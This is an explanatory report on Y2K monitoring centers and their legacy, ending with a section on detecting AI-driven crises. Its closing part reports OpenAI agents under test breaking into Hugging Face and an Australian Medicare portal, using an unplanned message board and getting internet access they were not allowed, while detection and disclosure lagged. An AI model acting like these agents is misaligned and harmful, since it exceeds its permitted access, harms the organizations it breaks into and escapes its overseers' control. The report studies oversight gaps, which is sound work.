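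The duplicate charges came from more than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order businesses that had not installed a free upgrade to their payment software. Customers could still pay by card, so checking whether the financial system was working would not have revealed the fault. Card companies normally saw 2,000 to 3,000 duplicates a day, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. In less than a week, the fault produced as many as they would usually see in five to eight months. The companies told regulators about it one day before the ICRS closed, and refused to settle the merchants' transactions until the merchants upgraded. More than 5,800 had upgraded by 19 January.

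The late payments and double charges were discovered last, although ordinary people were more likely to notice them than a gap in satellite data. The ICC had scheduled its busiest days around midnight on 31 December, when officials feared power and telephone failures.

### When the Pentagon told the public

Of the four, the satellite failure had the most direct route to the ICC, because the Defense Department had a secure line to the center's protected room. The public learned of it much later. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reported that the computer stopped at 7 p.m. The ground station belonged to the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, heard about the failure around 10:45 p.m. Rear Admiral Robert Willard had briefed reporters earlier that evening without knowing about it. According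 to CBS News' *Blind Eyes In The Sky*, Pentagon officials repeatedly said on New Year's Eve that the date change had not affected any American defense system.

Hamre announced the failure at noon on Saturday, 1 January, as the Department of Defense's transcript shows, and UPI's *Spy satellite had glitch* (2000) appeared the same day. CBS wrongly dated the Pentagon's admission to Tuesday, 4 January. Hamre learned of the failure nearly four hours after it happened, and the public learned of it after 17 hours.

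At a second briefing, on 4 January, a reporter asked whether the Pentagon had told Koskinen's center, the ICC, about the failure. Hamre replied that the original failure had been reported directly to the ICC, but he did not know when, according to the Department of Defense. If the report arrived that evening, the ICC knew about the most serious American failure of the night and could not tell the public.

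Hamre defended the delay on security grounds. American forces were on alert for terrorism, and he did not want to reveal a gap in reconnaissance while it was still open. This was a good reason to say nothing until the backup was running, but a weaker one the next morning, when the backup was meeting the military's most important needs and nobody had corrected the earlier assurances.

Hamre was not troubled that he learned of the failure hours late, because the people who had to fix it were already working on it. He was right as far as repairing the one ground station went, but officials elsewhere who were deciding whether the GMT rollover had passed safely would have wanted to know sooner.

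Accounts of the outage's length also differ. Hamre first said the station could not process data for two to three hours. On 4 January he said the backup was working by 11:45 p.m., which would make the gap nearly five hours. He put the return to normal operation on Sunday, 2 January, while Willemssen gave 3 January. Murray (2000), in *Defense*, described a three-day outage. The accounts differ partly because some count until the backup started and others until the main system returned.

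The cause took even longer to come out. Hamre explained on 4 January that the station was always in use, so engineers had no separate system to test and had checked the repair in segments, each of which worked. Inside Defense traced the first public report of the failed repair to UPI on 12 January. The next day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, said that the sections of the repair had not fitted together, according to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*. Another organization that had tested its repairs in pieces would have found this explanation more useful on New Year's Day than the news that a satellite system was down.

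By then, reporters doubted the official account. *Blind Spy* (Randle, 2000) described news reports that the breakdown had lasted longer and been more serious than the Pentagon had disclosed. Bacon said a Chicago Tribune story about a vast loss of information was wrong. He said the affair had become "a test of credibility" between the Pentagon and the press, according to the Department of Defense.

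Other repairs also caused trouble. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to prevent Y2K faults delayed utility bills to 20,000 customers by a month. In Milwaukee, the telephone company's update of its directory software for 2000 introduced so many errors into the government listings that the company agreed to reprint them. Errors like these can appear whenever someone installs or first uses new software, so a center that watches a single date will catch only some of them.

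### Thirty-two countries without an incident

The international record had larger gaps. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had posted no incidents on the IYCC's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The 32 included Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway, so poor communications or a shortage of computers cannot explain the missing reports.

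The committee's own list of faults suggests what was missing. Prison door systems failed in British Columbia, and Brazilian toll booths could not process receipts. A registry office in England recorded 1900 on birth certificates. In Norway, cash registers failed at 7-Eleven stores and hospital X-ray machines malfunctioned. The committee took these examples from news services and other sources it considered reliable, but it could not verify each one or confirm that the date change was responsible. Some of the 32 countries may therefore have been right to leave out a few of the faults journalists had attributed to them.

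The IYCC had heard about some of these faults. In January, Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* printed a preliminary version of the center's worldwide list, with entries for the Canadian prison doors, Brazilian toll roads and telephone failures in Australia. The list the IYCC published on 3 February had no entries for 12 of the countries in the preliminary version, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada and Germany. The IYCC called the published faults "confirmed", so its staff may have removed those that national coordinators had not verified. That would have made the list more reliable but less complete, and given each country some control over whether its faults appeared.

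The national fault totals probably reflect how hard each government looked and what it chose to pass on. Sweden, which had what the IYCC called a comprehensive reporting system, had recorded 87 minor faults by mid-January, in systems ranging from hospital admissions to parking meters. Japan, which required institutions to report even small faults, recorded 47. Norway posted none, but its computers are unlikely to have been so much better than Sweden's.

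Many faults also went unreported by design. Willemssen pointed out that the ICRS and Global Status Watch both concentrated on problems that reduced service, and that nobody had expected them to record every Y2K fault. A Canadian coordinator could reasonably have decided that a few faulty prison doors did not reduce government services across the country and therefore did not need to be reported.

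But the rule did not stop countries from reporting smaller faults. Grenada reported on 5 January that its customs service was using a manual system. A day later, Kazakhstan reported that staff at a power station had been controlling equipment by hand since 1 January, with 250 devices to manage at each power unit. Sudan reported that communications between two banks had been two days late. None of these countries said service had fallen. Australia and Germany could have posted similar entries, so the form explains only part of the gap.

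The Senate committee's explanation was that countries and companies had no incentive to report problems openly. They could fix the fault and carry on. Koskinen made a similar point about private companies on 3 January, when he said some were probably having glitches "and not reporting it to us."

Surveys suggest that the centers missed many faults. According to the committee's list, about 5 percent of private firms in Britain had computer failures, and more than 15 percent of small businesses in France had problems with finance, personnel or production systems. The committee did not verify these figures. Even if they are several times too high, they imply far more failures than any center recorded, and the IYCC's site listed no incidents for some countries, including Britain.

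### The IYCC's defense of self-reporting

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) advised others to "value self-reporting" because the national coordinators' forecasts had proved accurate. Outsiders had dismissed those forecasts as self-serving, assuming that officials would exaggerate their readiness to keep the public calm. According to the IYCC, most coordinators had instead been cautious, partly because a public that felt misled would react less predictably than one that had been warned.

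Fear of exposure explains well why the forecasts were accurate, but it applies much less to reports of faults after the rollover. A coordinator who promised in November that the power would stay on could expect the whole country to learn on 1 January whether that was true. If the same coordinator left a hospital's faulty X-ray machine off a website in January, very few people would ever know.

Self-reporting still had an advantage, since the people closest to a fault usually understood it best. The IYCC complained that outsiders who heard that a system was not ready often didn't ask what would happen if it failed. For equipment with built-in chips, a Y2K "failure" often meant that managers would get incorrect information while the service continued. An engineer at the plant could have explained this difference, which a reporter abroad might not have known to ask about.

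The IYCC also found that detailed information about products was more useful than detailed information about organizations. Test results for a particular medical device helped hospitals decide what to check. Confidential files on airports' readiness were usually no better than public information, and sometimes less accurate. The same was probably true of fault reports, since a hospital could act on the model number of a dialysis machine but not on a national rating for health care.

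Another of the IYCC's lessons, "beware information lag", is a reason not to rely on official reports alone. Governments took time to collect, summarize and check information before releasing it, so their public statements about readiness could be weeks or months out of date. News services were faster and reported more faults, but they also repeated false reports. A center therefore needed both journalists to find possible failures and officials to check them.

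### What the evaluators checked

Checking news reports was probably the ICC staff's most clearly useful work. In the best-documented case, a desk officer referred a false report about a hospital dispensing system to the Food and Drug Administration. Willemssen noted that other agencies had also disproved reports, but he did not say how many.

Willemssen based his verdict that reporting "generally worked as expected" on direct observation. GAO had placed people at the ICC, at FEMA's ten regional centers and at major federal agencies. They saw that reports came in, desk officers read them, and someone followed up on those that looked important. But he judged the system against what its designers expected, and they had not expected it to record every fault, so he did not treat the missing ones as a failure.

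The Senate committee also judged the ICC a success, but it was less detached than GAO because its staff had worked at a desk in the center and used the ICRS. The IYCC was largely judging its own work when it reported favorably on international cooperation.

All three evaluations appeared by the end of February 2000 and described a period with few emergencies. They are good evidence that the reporting networks worked and that people used them. None compared when a center learned of a fault with when someone acted on that information, so they can't show how much the monitoring helped.

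### Repairs over the weekend

One possible benefit was faster repair. Willemssen thought a key reason faults did so little harm was that organizations had used the weekend to find and correct them before the working week began. Most of that work was testing, in which people deliberately run a system to see whether it fails. The centers did monitoring, which meant collecting what testers, operators and customers had already noticed.

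At the Energy Department's Oak Ridge facility, staff tested a system that tracked nuclear material, although it did not normally run on weekends. After the rollover, one part of the software began labeling files with a four-digit year, but the part that transferred them expected two digits, so the transfer failed. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape and corrected the fault soon afterward. Inspectors from the General Services Administration and other agencies checked federal buildings and found problems such as faulty access controls. Major banks and exchanges tested their connections before opening for business.

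These people would have found the same faults without the ICC. They were at work because their own organizations had prepared for the weekend, and GAO had advised them to run such tests. The ICC might have encouraged some of them to prepare more carefully, but Willemssen did not credit it with the repairs.

If the centers sped up repairs, the effect should be clearest where two places had the same fault. Florida and Kentucky used the same telephone system for unemployment claims, and in both states it rejected claims from people who had earned money in 1999. Florida corrected its system on 4 January and Kentucky on 7 January. Eight other states used the system without reporting the fault. The delay was not serious, since technicians distributed a software patch and fewer than 150 people had to claim by mail. But nothing in this case suggests that sharing information nationally sped up Kentucky's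 repair.

Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight computer-aided dispatch servers failed, and staff dispatched officers manually until 19 January, when they had fixed all the servers. The ICC had a desk for tribal governments, but the center could not repair the servers, whether or not its staff knew about the failures. The police needed replacement servers or technicians more than a better description of the problem.

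The strongest evidence that the centers sped up repairs is the IYCC's alert about dialysis machines, because the IYCC used it to tell hospitals abroad what to check. But the IYCC's reports do not include the number of hospitals that found a fault because of the alert.

### Rumors and public confidence

The evidence that the centers helped control rumors is better, though it comes from a few cases. Someone who read about the faulty dispensing system could have concluded that hospitals were giving patients the wrong drugs. Without the center, the Food and Drug Administration might still have investigated, but perhaps only after more people had repeated the story.

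But officials can stop a rumor only if the public believes them, and the satellite failure made the Pentagon harder to believe. Some press accounts gave the impression that the United States had briefly lost all its reconnaissance satellites, and Hamre had to deny it. If he had announced the failure first and explained what was still working, reporters would have had less reason to suspect a cover-up. He thought protecting the system mattered more, which was defensible, but his choice made it harder to reassure the public.

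The IYCC made the broadest claim about confidence, writing that Global Status Watch had greatly reassured the public that the situation was under control. Its evidence was the number of participating countries, which shows how widely governments used the site but not whether it reassured readers. By New Year's Day, people could also see that they had electricity and a dial tone. A green rating from another country may have reassured someone with relatives or investments there, but no one measured this.

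Most of the dangerous behavior officials feared would also have come before midnight. During the autumn, people might have emptied their bank accounts, hoarded medicine or sold investments in developing countries. Some people did stockpile, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. According to the IYCC, there was no real panic because people correctly believed the world was ready. It credited that belief mainly to detailed statements about which systems were ready and what the contingency plans were, and said bland assurances had not worked. Reports on failures during the rollover came too late to affect that belief much, although the promise of quick information may have helped.

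### A response that no one had to make

The Senate committee was most enthusiastic about readiness to respond. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states and the territories were on duty together and in direct contact with FEMA because of a single hazard. The committee argued that these networks would have "dramatically increased" the country's ability to deal with large-scale disruption or terrorism, and that the senior officials at the ICC would have been valuable in a major crisis.

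Both claims are plausible, but the committee could only state them as conditionals. Having staff at their desks and telephone lines open saves time, but an agency might still distrust an early report, and two states might still disagree about which of them needed a generator more. Using the national picture to send help would have depended on resolving such questions, which nobody had to do that weekend.

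The satellite failure came closest to a test, but it left the main question unanswered. The Defense Department reported it to the ICC, but the station's own engineers diagnosed the problem and switched to a backup they had already rehearsed, so no other agency needed to act. Hamre thought the night had justified the Pentagon's spending because the right people were on hand, by which he meant the engineers.

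Koskinen also credited preparation, above all the repairs. In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he argued that if work had stopped two years before the rollover, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and payroll systems would have failed. Officials in Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 percent of the county's intelligent systems would have stopped. Koskinen took a list of about 90 faults around the world as a sign of what would have happened on a much larger scale. His argument is a reply to people who thought the repairs were a waste of money, but it does not show what the monitoring centers added once the repairs were complete.

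The threat was also smaller than officials had believed when they planned the ICC. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into equipment would fail. They predicted a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower, after tests in the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee. Those chips were one of the main reasons people feared that power stations and telephone exchanges would stop. The power grid would therefore probably have had few problems that night even without a center in Washington.

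To measure the effect of monitoring, a researcher would need two similar places with similar repairs, only one of them with a center, and a failure serious enough to show the difference. The rollover did not provide that comparison. Britain and Canada posted no incidents on the IYCC's site and came through without serious disruption, but both had their own national centers. Countries that started their repairs late did about as well as those that started early, which the IYCC attributed partly to better tools and shared information. Much of that sharing took place during repairs, months before any center began watching for failures.

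## Why the US center was closed and what outlived it

After the rollover, officials could not show how much the monitoring centers had helped, and within five months the US government had dismantled its own, the Information Coordination Center. OMB, the White House budget office, considered the center's job finished. Security officials wanted to keep it to deal with attacks on computers, a different job from the one it had done.

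### From leap day to dismantling

The ICC's last planned watch covered the leap day, 29 February. A Louisiana system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, rejected the date and was down for about ten hours. According to Willemssen, the state had other ways to check and reported that nobody should have gone without services. The Senate's Y2K committee also disbanded on 29 February, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to disband on 1 March.

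Sources disagree about when the ICC closed. Nextgov's *Year 2000 center closing shop* put the closure on 31 March, and Associated Press' *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* (2000) also put it in March. But Britt and Dorobek's *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* described OMB dismantling the center in May, and Dorobek's June article, *Y2K center director laments what might have been*, said it had closed "last month". Most likely, the ICC stopped operating at the end of March, around the time Koskinen's Council shut down, and OMB had the equipment removed in May. In the weeks between, people were still arguing about what to do with it.

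FEMA received about $4 million worth of equipment, roughly a twelfth of what the center had cost. The equipment included 300 desktop and notebook computers, 12 videoconferencing systems, 16 flat-screen monitors and a communications switch. Marc Wolfson, a FEMA spokesman, said the agency would spread the equipment among its offices and disaster sites and was "not re-creating another command center". By December, President-elect George W. Bush's transition team was working in the ICC's old rooms.

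### OMB's reasons

Sally Katzen, counselor to OMB's director, told Britt and Dorobek that the administration had intended the ICC only for Y2K and had always planned to close it after leap day. Senators had heard a plan in July 1999 to keep a small core staff until June 2000, but officials had promised only to apply the center's lessons, so closing it did not break a commitment.

She also had a budget to defend. FEMA had lent some of the equipment, and President Clinton's fiscal 2001 budget assumed that the agency would receive the rest. Without it, FEMA would be short of money.

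Katzen also questioned whether the center would work for anything else. The date change was a specific event with a set time frame, but cybersecurity was, in her words, "a much more challenging phenomenon". She thought the ICC had succeeded mainly because of the partnerships people formed there, which did not depend on "real estate, swivel chairs and modular desks". Koskinen agreed about the partnerships but said nobody had asked him about the center's future. He added that OMB and the White House had to consider budgets and relations between agencies.

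### The case for keeping it

Richard Clarke, of the National Security Council, wanted to make the ICC a base for rebuilding computer systems after an attack. Information technology officials who shared his concern told Dorobek that the government had worked to protect its systems but paid little attention to restoring them. The location was convenient because the Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office was in the same building.

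Senator Bennett, who had questioned the cost of such a short-lived center, now supported keeping it. Dorobek reported on 1 February, in *Bennett recommends shifting Y2K resources to security*, that Bennett agreed with Clarke. His support was consistent with his earlier doubts, because keeping the center open longer would have given the country more for its money.

Peter Kind most valued the ICC's working relationships among people from federal, state and local government and private industry. He thought the government had missed a "golden opportunity" to build similar relationships for infrastructure protection. According to Route Fifty's *Y2K center director calls its closing lost opportunity*, he saw the center as a model for other joint efforts.

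The strongest practical support came after a wave of denial-of-service attacks in February 2000, which flooded popular websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. Clinton met industry leaders and asked them to help protect the country's infrastructure. AT&T, Cisco and KPMG, which had helped build the ICC, then offered to pay its operating costs for a year if the government would host it.

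The two sides gave different accounts of what happened next. An unnamed industry official complained that the companies had waited for an answer until OMB said it was too late. Katzen said she had asked the companies which functions they wanted and what they would contribute, and was still waiting for their reply. The offer would have allowed time to settle these questions, but it covered only one year and came from three companies that had all done business with the center. Gordon Bendick, an AT&T manager who sold to the government, praised the ICC but accepted that OMB was making the hard decisions it was paid to make.

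Clarke also proposed that the ICC help restore failed systems, which had never been its job. That work would have required engineers, spare equipment and agreements with the private owners of most of the infrastructure, in addition to the building and contact list that the ICC would have provided.

Kind's case for preserving the relationships was better. Katzen was right that they did not depend on that particular building, but contacts fade when people return to their ordinary jobs and nobody is responsible for keeping in touch. Critics of the closure feared this. OMB could have met both Katzen's objection and Kind's by moving the contact lists, the exercises and a few staff to another office, at much lower cost than running the ICC.

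Even so, companies might not have kept reporting. The 1998 law that protected them when they shared information covered Y2K, not computer attacks. In June 2000, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a proposed Cyber Security Information Act, modeled in many respects on the Y2K law. Until Congress passed a similar law, a permanent center would have had to ask companies to disclose break-ins without the protection that had helped persuade them to discuss Y2K problems.

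### Whether status reports could reveal an attack

The ICC's database would have shown some attacks. If attackers had flooded a bank's website with traffic until customers couldn't use it, the bank or its trade association could have reported reduced service and changed the rating from green to yellow. Officials elsewhere could then have looked for similar trouble.

But an intruder who copies passwords usually wants the computer to keep working. Its owner would see normal service and might not discover the break-in for weeks, so under exception-based reporting the sector would stay green. Even after the discovery, reporting it could alarm customers, and organizations had been reluctant to admit much less damaging faults. On the day his committee disbanded, Bennett told the Senate that many people overseas "were simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems", according to Deseret News' *bennett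 disbands panel on y2k bug*.

A center that wanted to detect attacks therefore needed evidence from the computers themselves, such as logs of who had tried to connect to them. The ICC had arranged to get some through the SANS Institute, which trains computer security specialists. On 20 December 1999, Stephen Northcutt of SANS wrote to its members, asking them to send in suspicious network and log files until 5 January. *Ten Years of Volunteer Service and Going Strong* (Sachs, 2010) reprints the letter. SANS analysts would study the files for the ICC's cyber-assurance desk, pick out attack traffic, find the malicious code and warn people who could block it.

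This still depended on volunteers, but they only had to send a record of something odd for the analysts to compare with records from elsewhere. They did not have to decide whether a service had deteriorated or an attack had succeeded. SANS opened its Global Incident Analysis Center for this work on 21 December and kept it open after the rollover.

### The Lion worm

The SANS watch had its best-known success on 22 March 2001. Sensors around the world recorded more and more attempts to connect to port 53, which computers use for the internet's address directory. Esler (2009), in *It's been 10 years*, recalls that the attempts came from dozens of machines, then hundreds. Within an hour of the first report, several analysts agreed that a global incident was under way and alerted other specialists. They had a copy of the malicious program within three hours, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's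 *ISC History and Overview*.

The program was a worm, which spreads from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. It looked for Linux computers with a known flaw in their address software, stole their password files, installed hacking tools and made each infected machine search for others to infect. Analysts worked through the night on a tool to show organizations whether they had it. The SANS Institute's public warning, *ALERT! A DANGEROUS NEW WORM IS SPREADING ON THE INTERNET* (2001), is dated 7 a.m. on 23 March. Olavsrud reported in *Worm Targeting Linux Could Cause Serious Damage* (2001) that SANS had logged about 49,000 scans for vulnerable machines in two days.

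An organization that saw only a few of those scans would have had little reason to report them. The pattern appeared only when analysts combined records from many places. An infected company whose computers kept answering requests could have rated its service green throughout.

Most of this history comes from SANS, with some outside confirmation. Huger (2001), in *Administrivia*, told subscribers to a security mailing list that the SANS team had analyzed the worm with help from some of them. He also wrote that the worm "came to light here yesterday", so SANS may not have been the only group to notice it. Nobody appears to have measured how many infections the warning prevented. The method works better against worms, which probe thousands of machines, than against an intruder who quietly attacks one company.

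SANS renamed the service the Internet Storm Center. This private successor to the Y2K watch still operates, more than 20 years after the government center it was set up to help closed. Participants' software removes identifying details from firewall logs and sends them in automatically. Volunteers, who began taking 24-hour shifts around the end of 2003, check the logs for unusual patterns.

### What officials kept

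The government preserved less of the ICC's own reporting system. In February 2000, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem recorded that FEMA and individual states were evaluating how they could use the system. It is unclear whether any of them adopted it.

Clarke turned to Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies in one industry share news of threats and weaknesses with each other and the government. By mid-June, two existed, for financial services and telecommunications, and officials expected several more by the end of the year. These centers continued the kind of cooperation that trade associations had begun for Y2K. But each covered only one sector, so someone still had to combine their reports to see whether banks and telephone companies had the same problem.

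GAO published its lessons from Y2K in September 2000, after consulting agencies and bringing together 22 people from government and industry. It warned that the government must not lose the momentum of its Y2K work, and credited much of the success to leaders who gave the problem their undivided attention. It also identified two difficulties in protecting infrastructure: collecting the right type of data, and finding secure ways to analyze and share it. Both applied to the plan to reuse the ICC, whose data described services rather than attacks.

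The Senate committee counted nine congressional committees overseeing 15 agencies with funding for infrastructure protection. Bennett wanted a permanent committee for such issues, but other committees did not want to give up their authority. He settled for a working group on terrorism and network security.

The Senate committee also thought that an international body similar to the IYCC "could be useful in addressing future IT issues", but it gave no design or budget for one. The national coordinators kept in touch by e-mail and telephone, and by December they had turned to internet access and network security, the Associated Press reported. Bruce McConnell, the IYCC's former director, had predicted that people who worked together on Y2K would remember it in the next crisis. That may have been true for a few years, but a network that relies on memory weakens as its members change jobs.

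Some of the Y2K preparation remained useful without any center. In the summer of 2000, a supplier warned International Paper about defective circuit boards, and supervisors at its mill in Franklin, Virginia, used their Y2K equipment surveys to find the boards quickly.

### The agency that does the work now

The US government's main civilian center for responding to cyberattacks is now at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA descends from offices that worked alongside the ICC rather than directly from the ICC. Those offices include the National Infrastructure Protection Center and the National Communications System, which the government moved into the new department in 2003. Congress created CISA from the department's cyber and infrastructure branch in 2018.

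CISA has the permanent staff that the ICC's defenders wanted, but it has recently lost about a third of its workforce. It had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, June 2026) reported that lawmakers and experts doubted whether the agency could recover. The administration argued that it was refocusing CISA on defending federal networks and protecting critical infrastructure.

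On 25 November, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical jobs and expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* noted that the announcement did not give the effect on total staffing. Even with those hires and no further departures, the agency would be roughly 400 to 600 people short of its January 2025 level, depending on whether the earlier figure already counted the people added so far. Hiring is also slow. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

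The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would instead cut $385 million and about 867 positions. In August, House Democrats asked GAO to study the effects of the earlier staff losses (Geller 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). In September, they introduced a bill that would make CISA assess whether it has enough trained people, including for incident response and AI risks (MeriTalk, *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*).

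The proposed cuts would reduce the part of CISA's work that most resembles the ICC's. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at the November hearing that they would affect programs that warn states and utilities about threats. She gave an example from July 2026, when CISA identified a threat to water systems and briefed the people who might be affected. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead the agency, would not say whether he would ask for more or less money until he had studied the gaps.

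## Why AI-driven crises are harder to see than the date change

CISA has people on duty at all hours, but they also need recognizable signs of trouble to watch for. Officials watching the rollover knew the date and had a good idea of what a failure would look like. Countries in earlier time zones would reach midnight first, and nobody was trying to hide the faults. The organizations that filed reports also got something in return. A center for AI crises would lack most of these advantages, though it would have more of them when watching for outages than for attacks.

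### Outages, unauthorized agents and misuse

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as researching medical spending by searching websites, writing programs and collecting the figures. An AI-driven crisis is a situation in which the failure, unauthorized action or misuse of AI systems disrupts essential services, or is about to, on a scale that the affected organizations cannot handle separately. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet uses a narrower term, "AI-driven cyber incident", in its *Terms of Reference* for a review that followed a breach in 2026. The best-documented incidents of that year fell well short of a crisis, but they show how long it takes people to notice what AI systems have done.

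A crisis could begin with a correlated failure, in which many users fail together because they rely on the same model or provider. A widespread Y2K breakdown would also have been a correlated failure, but the shared flaw could now be in a single company's model, used by a bank's help desk, a hospital's records office and thousands of programmers.

A crisis could also begin with agents taking unauthorized actions that neither their developer nor their user intended, which AI companies call misalignment. Or a person could misuse AI deliberately, for example by ordering agents to break into a power company. The victim may be unable to tell a misaligned agent from one obeying a criminal, since both leave the same traces on the victim's computers.

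### The CrowdStrike outage

A large correlated failure that did not involve AI occurred on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed and could not restart normally, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated the next day that the update had affected 8.5 million devices.

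Nobody had a date to prepare for, and places further west could not learn from problems further east in time, because the update went out everywhere from 4:09 a.m. GMT. That was Friday afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. Australian offices were open and noticed quickly, but by then American computers were receiving the same file.

Governments learned what was happening mainly by calling people together. Australia convened its National Coordination Mechanism, which brings together federal agencies, the states and industry. Its National Cyber Security Coordinator, Michelle McGuinness, said publicly that nothing suggested a cyberattack. British officials met in COBR, the government's emergency committee. In the United States, CISA worked with CrowdStrike and with federal, state and local agencies to assess the effects. Officials arranged these meetings and calls on the day,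 whereas the ICC had a shared database and a reporting schedule before anything failed.

This worked fairly well because the failure was obvious. A crashed computer showed a blue error screen, and CrowdStrike knew the cause and announced it within hours. Governments mostly had to find out how far the damage extended, and even for that, the best early figure came from a company's own records.

### When the shared system is an AI model

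An outage at an AI provider is about as easy to notice. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that its engineers received alerts immediately when an overnight outage began on 9 June 2025. Users notice quickly too. On 20 August 2026, Australians began complaining around 9 a.m. to Downdetector, a website that counts fault reports, with a spike of 877 reports at about 10:11 a.m. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI outage impacts logins, ChatGPT and APIs* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the problem on its status page.

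A government official could have learned from these sources that ChatGPT was down, but not whether a hospital or water company had stopped work because of it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its partly machine-written entry *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) concluded that a worldwide outage that July had not itself caused harm as the monitor defines it. That rule is sensible for counting injuries and violations of rights, but a monitoring center that followed it would treat an outage as harmless until someone found a service that depended on the failed model.

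Wrong answers would be much harder to detect. Suppose a provider updated its model and the new version made more mistakes about drug doses. The status page would show no outage, but every customer would be exposed to the same errors. Y2K faults could also produce wrong data, but a clerk who saw a bill dated 1900 knew what had gone wrong. Nothing in a fluent paragraph shows that the dose it gives is wrong, and each hospital that caught such an error might take it for an isolated mistake.

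### Nine days to identify the agents at Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack, but Hugging Face did not know that. Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. According to Dubach, who retraced the company's timeline, the agents' access ended on 13 July.

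Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. It said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that the company had reported it to the police. The company could not identify the model. The attacker might have been using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Both explanations assumed that somebody had ordered the attack.

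Analysts had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. They first gave the records to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

OpenAI took longer to recognize its own agents. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. A new internal alert on 19 July did not at first seem connected, according to a technical report OpenAI published that August. On 20 July, its staff found material that pointed to Hugging Face, and the two companies compared findings. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)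 covered the public announcement on 21 July.

Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after 11 July, the public heard about the attack after five days, and OpenAI identified the agents after nine. Hugging Face published before it knew who was responsible, which probably helped OpenAI identify the agents sooner, because OpenAI could then compare its own alerts with an outside event.

OpenAI had also received warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unplanned message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but they advised that the test could continue. Another alert on 5 July led them to a serious compromise of OpenAI's research systems. They took the affected system offline, then resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging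 Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) judged that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The technical report adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The tools raised alerts two weeks before the attack, but OpenAI had no one to put them together and ask whether the agents might be affecting anyone outside the company.

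Outsiders could study the agents' behavior only after OpenAI let them in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI could redact the account. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Hugging Face could count actions on its own servers but could not have counted these agents.

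### Eighty-three days before an e-mail to Australia

In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the intrusion. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages, released on 23 November 2026.

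| Event | Date in eastern Australia | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the e-mail | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
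| Prime minister's office, National Cyber Security Coordinator and AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 92 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. Counting from that American date to the Australian date of the e-mail gives 84 days, which is one day too many.

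OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn what its agent had done, and then told nobody in the Australian government for at least another 29. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He now thought it better to tell people early, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

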